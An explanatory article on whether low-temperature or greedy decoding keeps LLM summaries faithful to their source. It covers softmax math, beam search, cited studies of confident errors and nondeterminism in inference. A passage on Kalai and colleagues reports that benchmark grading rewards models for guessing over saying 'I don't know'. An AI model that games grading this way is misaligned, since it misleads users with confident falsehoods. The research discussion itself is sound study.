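# Does deterministic decoding make AI summaries faithful to their source?

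## What is a faithful summary, and what does lowering the temperature do?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes a summary one small piece of text at a time. The model gives every possible next piece a probability, and a separate procedure, the decoder, picks one. Most decoders pick partly at random, so the same document can produce a different summary each time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the decoder always picks the most probable piece, which engineers call deterministic decoding. AI summaries sometimes contain things that are not in the document. Many people who build with these models set the temperature to zero, or close to it, because they believe this keeps the summary true to the document.

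Some of that advice comes from the companies that sell the models. OpenAI tells developers in its prompt-writing guide that a temperature of 0 "is best" for most factual uses, but cautions in the same passage that randomness and "truthfulness" are different things. Cohere recommends about 0.1 to 0.3 for question answering and summarisation, and warns that high temperature means "less grounding", or less reliance on the text the user supplies.

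Researchers also choose low temperatures to keep summaries accurate. Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Text Summarization*, had eight models summarize radiology reports, patients' questions, progress notes and doctor-patient conversations. They first tried temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on GPT-3.5, found that 0.1 scored best and used it for every model. They added that a low value seemed intuitively right for factual summaries, where avoiding hallucination is a high priority. Aly, Soliman and AbdelAziz (2025), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks*, tried the same three values and also kept 0.1, because likelier words favour accuracy and higher temperatures risk hallucinated terms. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) started at 0.4 because a summary must not alter the information in the text, then repeated the work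 at 0.9 as a check.

Templin, Perez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 120 medical papers in *Addressing 6 challenges in generative AI for digital health*. Hallucination came up in 77 of them, but only 11 suggested changing model parameters to deal with it, while 49 recommended expert review. Changing parameters seems more popular among consultants. The GDELT Project's *Hallucinating Detail in Simple Summaries* describes temperature 0.0 as "widely-touted" for eliminating hallucination, and reports that it failed on a television news transcript.

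The question is becoming moot for the strongest commercial models, because developers can no longer set the temperature on some of them and are advised not to change it on others. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the temperature setting whenever the model reasons before it answers, which GPT-6 Astra always does. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells them to omit it. Google still offers the setting on Gemini 3 but strongly recommends the default of 1.0, according to guidance quoted in *HalluHard* (2026), a hallucination benchmark. The setting remains in use on Cohere's models, on some smaller OpenAI models with reasoning switched off, and on the open models that hospitals and companies run on their own machines.

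### Faithful is not the same as true

A summary is faithful when its source, the document the model summarises, supports every statement in it, whether or not those statements are true. Suppose a report says that 212 people took part in a medical trial when the real number was 221. A summary that repeats 212 is faithful even though the figure is wrong. If the model instead writes 221, perhaps because the correct number appeared in its training data, the summary is accurate but unfaithful.

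Researchers use "hallucination" as an umbrella term, which blurs this distinction. Van Veen and colleagues define it as factually incorrect text, while the benchmark *LongNovel* (2026) uses it for places where a summary departs from the novel. A hallucination rate therefore means little without a definition of the term. "Fabrication" is narrower and refers to content that the source neither contains nor implies.

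Here is a short invented source:

> In an eight-week trial of 212 adults with mild asthma, the new inhaler reduced night-time coughing. It did not reduce asthma attacks. Two participants left the trial because of a racing heartbeat.

And here are four faulty summaries of it:

| Fault | Summary | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | In adults with mild asthma, the inhaler reduced night-time coughing over eight weeks but not attacks. Two participants left with a racing heartbeat, which stopped once they gave up the drug. | The recovery is plausible, but the source contains nothing about it. |
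| Omission | In adults with mild asthma, the inhaler reduced night-time coughing over eight weeks but not attacks. | The side effect, which a prescriber needs, is missing. |
| Negation flip | In adults with mild asthma, the inhaler reduced night-time coughing and attacks over eight weeks. Two participants left with a racing heartbeat. | The source denies the effect on attacks. |
| Lost qualifier | In people with asthma, the inhaler reduces night-time coughing but not attacks. Two participants left with a racing heartbeat. | "Adults", "mild" and "eight weeks" are gone, so the finding now covers children, severe cases and long-term use. |

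The omission differs from the other cases because every sentence that remains has support, so the summary is faithful in the strict sense but still unsafe to rely on. Calling something an omission also requires a judgement about what the reader needed, which can't be made from the source alone. Evaluators often ignore omissions, and the instructions for the automatic judge in *LongNovel* rule out any deduction for them. The instructions are also lenient on lost qualifiers. A summary that generalises its object or changes the intensity of a claim can still earn three points out of five, and the judge has to name a type of hallucination only for scores below three. The judge's score is an example of a faithfulness metric, which is a score that a trained classifier or another language model automatically assigns for how well a source supports a summary.

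Van Veen and colleagues ran GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.1 to summarize clinical material. It put "eosinophilia" (an excess of one type of white blood cell) on the problem list of a patient who did not have it, and it left a history of high blood pressure off another list. The human experts also made mistakes, including listing a urinary infection that the patient did not have, and the ten physicians who compared the two sets of summaries found fewer errors in GPT-4's. The near-zero temperature is therefore compatible with good summaries, but it did not prevent false additions or omissions.

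Van Veen and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.1 after trials that measured how closely the model's summaries matched human-written ones, not whether they were faithful to the source. As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9, ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two summaries share in the same order, gaps allowed, fell from 28.1 to 27.1 to 25.4. MEDCON, which compares medical concepts, fell from 28.2 to 27.5 to 25.3. BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, barely changed (89.6, 89.7, 89.3), and BLEU, another measure of word overlap, was 4.9, 4.9 and 4.3. Overall, the scores were slightly better at low temperature, but the team later found that all four had correlations of only about 0.2 with the physicians' preferences.

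The temperature table of Aly and colleagues has the same limit, since it reports only ROUGE and BERTScore against reference summaries, and its results are more mixed than their conclusion. On news articles, ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, was 37.44 at temperature 0.1 and 38.38 at 0.5. On chat dialogues it barely changed. The only large difference was on scientific papers, where ROUGE-1 was 49.74 at 0.1 but 40.20 and 39.29 at the higher settings, yet BERTScore on the same papers rose slightly with temperature. The news scores at 0.1 also exactly match the BERTScore they report elsewhere for Gemma-7B and the ROUGE scores they report for a different model, Mistral-7B, so temperature may not be the only thing that changed from row to row.

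An inaccurate summary can even resemble the reference more closely than an accurate one does. If the human reference is "The inhaler reduced coughing but not attacks", the inaccurate summary "The inhaler reduced coughing and attacks" shares five words with it and gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.77 out of 1. The accurate paraphrase "Coughing fell; attacks were unchanged" shares two words and gets 0.33.

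### What the temperature setting changes

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To continue a summary, the model takes in the instruction, the source and whatever it has already written, and computes a raw score, written z, for each token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the temperature T enters there:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

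The probability of token i is proportional to exp(z_i / T), where z_i is the token's score and T is the temperature. Dividing by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the scores by a T below 1 increases the differences between them, so the highest-scoring token gains probability and the others together lose it. A T above 1 shrinks the differences and flattens the distribution.

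Suppose the summary so far reads "The inhaler reduced coughing", and the next token can only be "but" (starting "but not attacks"), "and" (starting "and attacks", the negation flip) or "in". Let their scores be 2, 1 and 0.

| Next token | Score z | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| but | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 99.995% |
| and | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 0.005% |
| in | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | practically 0 |

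The decoder picks the token that leads toward the flip about one time in four at T = 1, roughly one time in nine at T = 0.5, and about once in 22,000 runs at T = 0.1. This is the case for lowering the temperature, and it is stronger for longer summaries. If a summary has 100 points where one wrong token has a 1% chance and one right token has 99%, and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one wrong draw is 63% at T = 1. At T = 0.5, each wrong token's chance drops to about one in 10,000, and the chance of at least one wrong draw in the whole summary drops to about 1%.

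If we swap two of the scores, so that "and" has 2 and "but" has 1, lowering the temperature raises the probability of the flip from 66.5% to near certainty. A reader who ran the model several times at T = 1 would sometimes see the correct version, but at T = 0.1 it would almost never appear. Temperature rescales the model's scores and cannot reorder them. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*, a set of teaching pages, states, "Temperature doesn't change what the model knows."

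A decoding-induced error occurs when the decoder draws an unlikely token, and it disappears when the decoder takes the most probable one. A model-induced error is one to which the model assigns the highest probability, so deterministic decoding reproduces it. Model-induced errors do occur. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) studied confident factual errors, in which a model gives a wrong entity, by sampling ten answers at a range of temperatures. At 0.5 and below, 82–86% of the answers repeated the same wrong entity. At 0.7, the figure was still 68.4% for a Mistral model and 72.3% for a Qwen model, and the correct entity appeared in fewer than 7.1% of the answers. The experiment tested facts about the world, so its percentages don't carry over to summaries, where the right answer is in the text given to the model.

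### Greedy decoding, nucleus sampling and beam search

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token. Setting the temperature to zero has the same effect. The sampling formula divides by the temperature, T, so it is undefined at zero. As T approaches zero, though, the top token's probability approaches 100% unless another token ties with it, so software skips the formula at zero and picks the top token. Google Cloud's *Experiment with parameter values* also describes temperature zero as picking the most probable token, but adds that a small amount of variation is still possible.

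Greedy decoding never revises a token it has chosen. If it picks "and" after "coughing", the next token has to continue a sentence that is already more likely to make the wrong claim. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) lists this spread of early errors among the causes of hallucination. It also notes that greedy and beam search choose text by its likelihood, which doesn't guarantee correctness.

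Nucleus sampling, which many interfaces label top-p, draws the next token at random from the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* gives the example of three tokens with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With p at 0.5, the decoder can draw only the first or second. This removes improbable tokens, which include much of the nonsense, but does less about a wrong token that is fairly probable. In the inhaler example at T = 1, a p of 0.9 removes "in" but keeps "but" and "and". Those two now share all the probability, so the chance of "and" rises from 24.5% to 26.9%.

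People often set temperature and top-p together without noticing that one can make the other irrelevant. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* used a temperature of 0 for reproducibility and a top-p of 0.9 to leave room for creative expression. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, which top-p never excludes, so the top-p value has no effect.

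Beam search keeps several partial texts at each step, extends all of them, and returns the one with the highest overall score, usually the product of its tokens' probabilities. It can find a more probable text that greedy decoding misses. Suppose "but" has a probability of 0.5 and its best continuation 0.4, while "and" has 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9. Greedy decoding takes "but" and ends with a text of probability 0.20. A beam search that keeps two candidates returns the "and" text, which is the flipped summary, because its probability is higher, at 0.36.

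Like greedy decoding, beam search involves no chance, so it is deterministic. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), both can commit to a highly likely token that leads down a wrong path, while sampling too freely introduces random errors. The paper recommends lower temperatures as one way to reduce hallucination, but notes that too low a value can cause repetition.

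### Three claims in one belief

People who recommend temperature zero for summaries may mean any of three things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the output is repeatable, meaning that the same source and prompt always give the same summary. Cohere promises this in its documentation, which says a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output". Google Cloud's caveat about variation shows that providers disagree even on this claim. Repeatability matters to anyone who has to audit a system, but it does not make a summary correct, since a decoder could return the flipped inhaler summary every time.

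A stronger claim is that lowering the temperature makes the output wrong less often. Van Veen and colleagues, and Aly and colleagues, had this in mind when they chose a temperature of 0.1. Whether it holds depends on the mix of errors. Lowering the temperature should remove most unfaithful statements if most are decoding-induced, as in the 100-token calculation, but if most are model-induced, it will remove few and may make some of them occur more regularly.

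The third and strongest claim is that the output is not wrong. Hardly anyone defends it explicitly, but some authors assume it by moving straight to it from the first claim. A clear example is *Multimodal LLM-driven IoT digital healthcare platform for intelligent dysphagia dietary monitoring*, which describes a system that inspects photographs of meals for people who have trouble swallowing. The developers used greedy decoding, or a temperature of 0.01, so that the same image would always get the same classification, "thereby eliminating the safety risks" of random hallucinations. Their test supports the weaker claim that low temperature helps, because the rate of missed hazards increased with temperature. But at 0.01 one of the models, Qwen-VL-Max, still had a false-negative rate of 9.2%.

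## Why can a model's most probable summary be false to the source?

Lowering the temperature makes decoding-induced errors rarer and model-induced errors more common, and the softmax formula shows by how much. Suppose a summary has reached a point with only two possible continuations, one that agrees with the source and one that doesn't, and the model gives the wrong one probability p at T = 1. These probabilities are proportional to exp(z), and exp(z / T) is exp(z) raised to the power 1/T, so the chance of the wrong continuation at temperature T is

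p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, which squares the odds. A wrong continuation with a probability of 30% has odds of 3 to 7, which become 9 to 49, so its probability falls to 15.5%. If its probability is 60%, the odds of 3 to 2 become 9 to 4, and its probability rises to 69%.

| Chance of the wrong continuation at T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 | T = 0 (greedy) |
|---|---|---|---|
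| 5% | 0.3% | practically 0 | 0% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 0.02% | 0% |
| 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% | 100% |

Greedy decoding removes the decoding-induced errors in the 5% and 30% rows, but it makes the model-induced error in the 60% row in every run. A reader can't tell from a single summary written at T = 1 which kind of error it contains.

A real summary makes many claims, and some are more likely to be wrong than others. For example, two summaries might make ten claims each. In summary A, eight claims each have a 5% chance of being wrong at T = 1, and two each have a 60% chance. In summary B, nine claims each have a 20% chance, and one has a 60% chance. The expected number of errors in each summary is the sum of its ten probabilities.

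| Expected errors | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 | T = 0 (greedy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.97 | 2.0 |
| Summary B | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 1.0 |

For summary A, greedy decoding is worse than plain sampling. It removes eight small risks that together added 0.4 errors on average, but it makes two likely errors certain. A temperature of about 0.6 works best, averaging just under 1.4 errors. For summary B, greedy decoding cuts the errors by more than half, but the one that remains appears in every run. Greedy decoding would never produce an error-free version of either summary, while sampling at T = 1 would do so in about 11% of runs for A and 5% for B.

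The calculation assumes that the claims are independent and that each is a single choice between two options. In a real summary, an early mistake can lead to later ones. The tables show the direction of the effect, but only experiments on real summaries can show how many errors of each kind occur.

### Learning from unfaithful summaries

A model can give an unsupported statement the highest probability because its training data contained similar statements. For years, researchers trained summarisers on documents paired with human-written summaries, adjusting the model to make each human summary as probable as possible. This training rewards the model for matching the human summary, whether or not the document supports what that summary says.

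In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) checked how faithful the human summaries were in XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, each paired with a one-sentence summary. Each summary is the journalist's introductory sentence, so it often contains background that the article itself doesn't repeat. For 500 articles, three trained annotators read the journalist's sentence and four models' summaries, and marked any words the article did not support. The researchers counted a summary as hallucinated if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common.

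| | Contradicts or distorts the article | Adds something from outside it | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Four models | 16.9–19.9% | 63.3–71.5% | 73.1–79.3% |

More than three quarters of the human summaries were therefore unfaithful, and the models' summaries were unfaithful about as often. Training on such summaries can explain why the models added material that wasn't in the source, since the journalists did so even more often. It explains the distortions less well, because they were more than twice as common in the models' summaries as in the journalists'. Maynez and colleagues also concluded that the training data was only part of the problem.

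The researchers presumed that the background journalists added was true, but over 90% of the models' additions were wrong. For an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, the journalist's summary added the year 2016, which the article didn't mention. One model had learned to add details from outside the article but not to get them right, and called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", a first name that the article never uses.

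The models predate general-purpose chatbots, and XSum is an extreme case because of where its summaries come from. The percentages don't apply to current models, which learn from a much wider range of text. But that text also includes headlines and introductions written by people who knew more than the article contained, so training probably still pushes models, though less strongly, to add details that aren't in the source.

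### When background knowledge outweighs the source

The probability of the next token depends on both the source and what the model learned in training. Maynez and colleagues argue that a model that relies too little on the document will behave like an open-ended text generator and fill the summary with plausible additions. The risk should be greatest when the source reports something unusual. Suppose a trial report says that an asthma drug reduced coughing but not attacks. If most texts about asthma drugs in the training data describe treatments that reduce both, the model may assign a higher probability to "and attacks" than to "but not attacks", even with the report in the prompt.

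Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, give an example of a summary whose faithfulness depends on one word. At one point, their model gives "World" a higher probability than "British", so greedy decoding always chooses "World". That choice leads to a hallucination in the finished summary, whereas "British" leads to a faithful one.

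Their remedy is to add information that the model's probabilities don't contain. Before choosing a token, the decoder drafts the rest of the summary for each candidate, and an automatic metric scores each draft for faithfulness to the source. The decoder then chooses the token with the best combination of probability and faithfulness score. They also looked at the lists of candidate summaries that beam search produces. Longer lists contained more faithful summaries, but the most probable summary was only slightly more faithful, so the model could write a more faithful summary than the one it ranked first. These were small models that specialised in summarising news, so the result shows that the problem exists but not how common it is in current systems.

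### Training that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confident errors to two stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate the distribution of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, compare writing a valid response with the easier task of judging whether a given response is valid. They turn the language model into a judge by counting a response as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Then they consider how often this judge would be wrong on an even mix of valid responses and random wrong ones. Their theorem is

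err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model produces a wrong response, and err_iiv is the judge's error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). V_c and E_c are the sets of valid and wrong responses to a prompt c. The last term, δ, is the model's miscalibration, the gap between its probabilities and the real frequencies, which pretraining tends to make small. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, no judge can do well, so the model must make errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

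In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model, often to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that confident errors survive because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. They found this kind of grading in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, and propose telling the model in the prompt that mistakes lose points. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model has more than a 90% chance of being right.

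This argument only partly applies to summarising. The theorem covers prompts, which can contain a document, and long responses, which Kalai and colleagues count as errors if they contain at least one falsehood. But the birthday example concerns facts that a model has to recall, whereas a summary's facts are already in the prompt. Another problem is the formula's second term, which divides the largest number of valid responses to any prompt by the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt. A birthday question has two valid responses, the date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. A long document has an enormous number of acceptable summaries, so if the prompts include long and short sources, the bound can fall below zero and become meaningless.

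The argument about guessing applies more directly. Leaving out a doubtful detail in a summary is equivalent to saying "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for that either. A benchmark that rewards complete summaries and doesn't penalise unsupported details would favour a model that includes doubtful details. Kalai and colleagues did not test this on summaries.

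Kalai and colleagues also show that a model can err even when the prompt contains everything it needs. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. They attribute these errors to the model's poor fit to the task. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, correctly counted one. A model that misreads a sentence in a source makes a similar error, and no decoder setting fixes it.

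The theorem is about the total probability of wrong responses, which is the error rate when sampling at T = 1. Greedy decoding can have a higher or lower error rate. Suppose a model gives "I don't know" half of the probability and spreads the rest almost evenly over 365 possible birthdays. Sampling produces a wrong date about half the time, but greedy decoding always produces "I don't know". If post-training then rewards guessing and moves the probability of "I don't know" onto the dates, greedy decoding returns the same date every time, almost certainly a wrong one.

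### Errors with high certainty

A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty, even to a question that it can answer correctly. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied such cases in *HACK*, testing versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma on trivia and general-knowledge questions. They counted any answer that differed from the dataset's as a hallucination.

To find out which answers a model already knew, they asked it each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the answer as known if all six replies were correct, which was true for about 66% of the questions in the TriviaQA dataset and 31% in Natural Questions. They then asked the model the known questions again with different introductions, some of which simply asked it to be accurate. Between 3% and 14% of the answers became wrong. Llama, for example, had correctly named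 the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" under greedy decoding when instructed to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated samples. They set the cut-off for certainty at the value that best separated wrong answers from right ones.

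On average, 9% to 43% of the wrong answers were above the cut-off, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure. For the basic Mistral model on Natural Questions, changing the measure from the gap between the top two tokens to semantic entropy lowered the share from 42% to 20%.

Models trained to follow instructions could be even more certain when wrong. About a fifth of the basic Mistral model's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-following version's had a probability of at least 0.9. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises a token's probability from 0.9 to at least 0.988. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with several of the same authors, also found high-certainty errors across models and datasets.

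These experiments are limited evidence about summaries. The models answered from memory, without a document, and the researchers reworded the prompts to bring out errors. They list questions that come with a source text as future work. But in summaries too, a model's certainty, which low temperature increases, is an imperfect guide to correctness.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested whether larger models make fewer errors of this kind. They gave science and trivia questions to nine Qwen and Llama models, the largest with 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For each wrong greedy answer, they drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the greedy answer, and inconsistent otherwise. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent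 errors or slightly more.

Self-consistent and inconsistent errors are both errors in the greedy answer, so decoding at temperature zero reproduces both. Repeated sampling can expose the inconsistent ones. On science questions, semantic entropy separated the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's inconsistent errors from its correct answers with a score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For self-consistent errors, the score was 0.46. A different model may catch more of the self-consistent errors, since the largest Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model made a self-consistent error.

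Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a case in which sampling helps reveal an error. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. They call such arbitrary errors confabulations, and distinguish them from errors that a model repeats because it learned them from its training data. At temperature zero, the model would give one of the two answers every time, so a user would not see the variation that could warn them it was nearly as likely to give the other.

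### The most probable text can be a bad one

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text, as the beam search example showed. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of decoding methods, therefore treats greedy decoding as an approximate search. Research on translation suggests that a better search would not necessarily produce better summaries.

According to the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), translation researchers distinguish search errors, in which the decoder misses the highest-scoring text, from model errors, in which the model scores a worse text above a better one. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) separated the two with a slow search method that is guaranteed to find the most probable translation. Because each added token lowers a translation's total probability, the method can abandon a partial translation once it scores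 below the best complete one found so far.

A test on 2,169 sentences compared ordinary decoders with an exact search for the model's most probable translation. Greedy decoding missed that translation for 73.6% of the sentences, beam search with ten candidates for 57.7%, and beam search with 100 candidates for 53.6%. But for 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was an empty text. The ordinary decoders worked well because they failed to find the translation the model rated highest, and beam search with ten candidates scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, while the exact search scored only 2.1.

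An empty text can be a model's most probable output because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks as the text gets longer. If each token in a 20-token translation has a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of about 1.2%. An empty output with a probability of 2% is more probable, although sampling would return it only about once in 50 runs. Stahlberg and Byrne found that the problem was worse for long sentences, and that excluding very short outputs still left a bias towards shorter ones. An empty summary would be faithful in the strict sense that it contains no unsupported statements, but it would omit everything in the source.

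Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, found the same behaviour in the language model LLaMA-7B. Its most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions, compared with 16% and 7.7% for two versions trained further on instructions and full responses. Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad most probable output. For example, a scientific paper might have 2^100 equally good abstracts, each with a tiny probability. If some training examples contain one of ten stock bad outputs instead, a bad output becomes the most probable text once those examples exceed about 8 in 10^30, even though sampling would almost never produce it.

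They also give an opposite example, in which searching for the most probable text works better. If each word of a 100-word story has a one in ten chance of being misspelled, a sampled story contains ten mistakes on average. The most probable story contains none, because the correct spelling of each word is more likely than the misspelling. Lowering the temperature fixes scattered mistakes like these, but not a stock error that is more probable than any one of many good alternatives.

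Greedy decoding can choose a false statement even when the model puts most of its probability on the correct meaning, because that probability may be split among several wordings. Suppose the model has written "The inhaler reduced coughing" and gives a probability of 0.4 to "and", which leads to the false claim that it also reduced attacks. It gives 0.2 each to "but", "while" and "without", which all lead to the correct statement. Sampling at T = 1 produces the correct statement 60% of the time. At T = 0.5, the false claim rises from 40% to 57%, and greedy decoding produces it every time.

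## Does temperature zero give the same summary every time?

Developers who send an identical request twice at temperature zero often get two different texts back. In theory the texts should match, because the same model, prompt and source should produce the same scores, and greedy decoding always picks the highest-scoring token.

### How identical requests produce different texts

A computer stores only a limited number of digits for each number, so the total it gets can depend on the order in which it adds the terms. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds 1230 and 4 first, it rounds 1234 to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1238, which it rounds to 1240. Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI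 company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

A model computes its score for each token through a vast number of such additions. Thinking Machines Lab attributes the varying output to changes in batch size. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the number depends on how busy the server is. The chip divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so it adds the same numbers in a different order, and the scores change slightly. Another common explanation is that a chip's many processors finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab rejects this because a chip that repeats exactly the same calculation gets exactly the same result.

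The change usually has no effect, because the top token leads by a wide margin. But suppose that after "The inhaler reduced coughing" the scores are 2.00001 for "but" and 2.00000 for "and". If rounding raises the second score by 0.00002, greedy decoding switches to "and", which leads to the negation flip. At T = 1, the same change would move each token's probability by about 0.0005 percentage points. Greedy decoding is more sensitive to rounding than sampling because it can turn a tiny difference in scores into a different word. Every later token depends on that word, so the two texts can diverge completely.

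Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, ending with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The engineers then rewrote the calculations so that the chip adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The fix slows generation. On a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running models on one's own servers,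 adopted the same approach.

A later experiment supports this explanation and suggests that the slowdown has shrunk. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) had models judge whether medical device documents met regulatory requirements. When eight senders used one server at once, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B gave varying text on 58 of 70 prompts and changed its verdict on five. With the batch fix switched on, all 350 outputs matched those from requests sent one at a time, and the run took 18% longer. Suzuki's employer sells a deterministic system of this kind.

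Even with the fix, the guarantee holds only for one type of chip and one software configuration. When Suzuki moved the system to a different Nvidia chip, 30 of 650 verdicts changed although the prompts were identical. Without the fix, results can differ even between two servers with the same type of chip. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) measured fabrication rates of 24.0% and 21.6% on two such servers for one model at temperature zero.

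### How much the output varies

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. On accounting questions, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for 66.7% of the questions, but produced identical text for only 4.6%. On some tasks, a model's best and worst runs differed in accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points. Longer outputs varied more, so summaries may vary more than multiple-choice answers. When the researchers ran the smallest model on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, its output stopped varying.

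Some models vary their output much more than others. Lee (2026), in *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, asked three models for exercise plans for six invented people, 20 times each at temperature zero. All 120 of GPT-4.1's plans were different, compared with 84 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 33 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The wording varied more than the content. GPT-4.1's plans were also the most alike in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.955 out of 1. The counts are approximate because Lee used Claude to extract the plan from each response before comparing them, which could have added or removed differences.

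Temperature zero still removes most of the variation on models that apply it. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the number of distinct texts from GPT-4o-mini was 24% of the number of runs at temperature zero and 98.7% at 0.7. Small changes to the prompt raised the figure at temperature zero to 57%, so a user who rewords a request slightly may get a different summary even from a fairly stable system.

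### Providers are withdrawing the setting

In October 2026, Suzuki sent the same 70 prompts to seven commercial models, each through two routes, and requested temperature zero wherever possible. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models in the test rejected the setting, Google's ignored it, and only the older Claude Haiku 4.5 applied it. The table shows how many of the 70 prompts gave different results across five runs on the same day.

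| Model and route | Temperature 0 | Verdict | Cited passages | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, own server with the batch fix | Applied | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | Applied | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic | Applied | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google | Ignored | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Rejected | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic | Rejected | 11 | 23 | 70 |

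The temperature setting is a poor guide to how stable a service is. Gemini 3.8 Flash ignores the setting, yet it never changed its verdict within a day. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict within a day on four prompts at temperature zero when Suzuki accessed it through Anthropic. Gemini's verdicts did change on one or two prompts between the first day and the second, which a one-day test would have missed. The cited evidence was less stable than the verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 prompts but cited different passages on 23.

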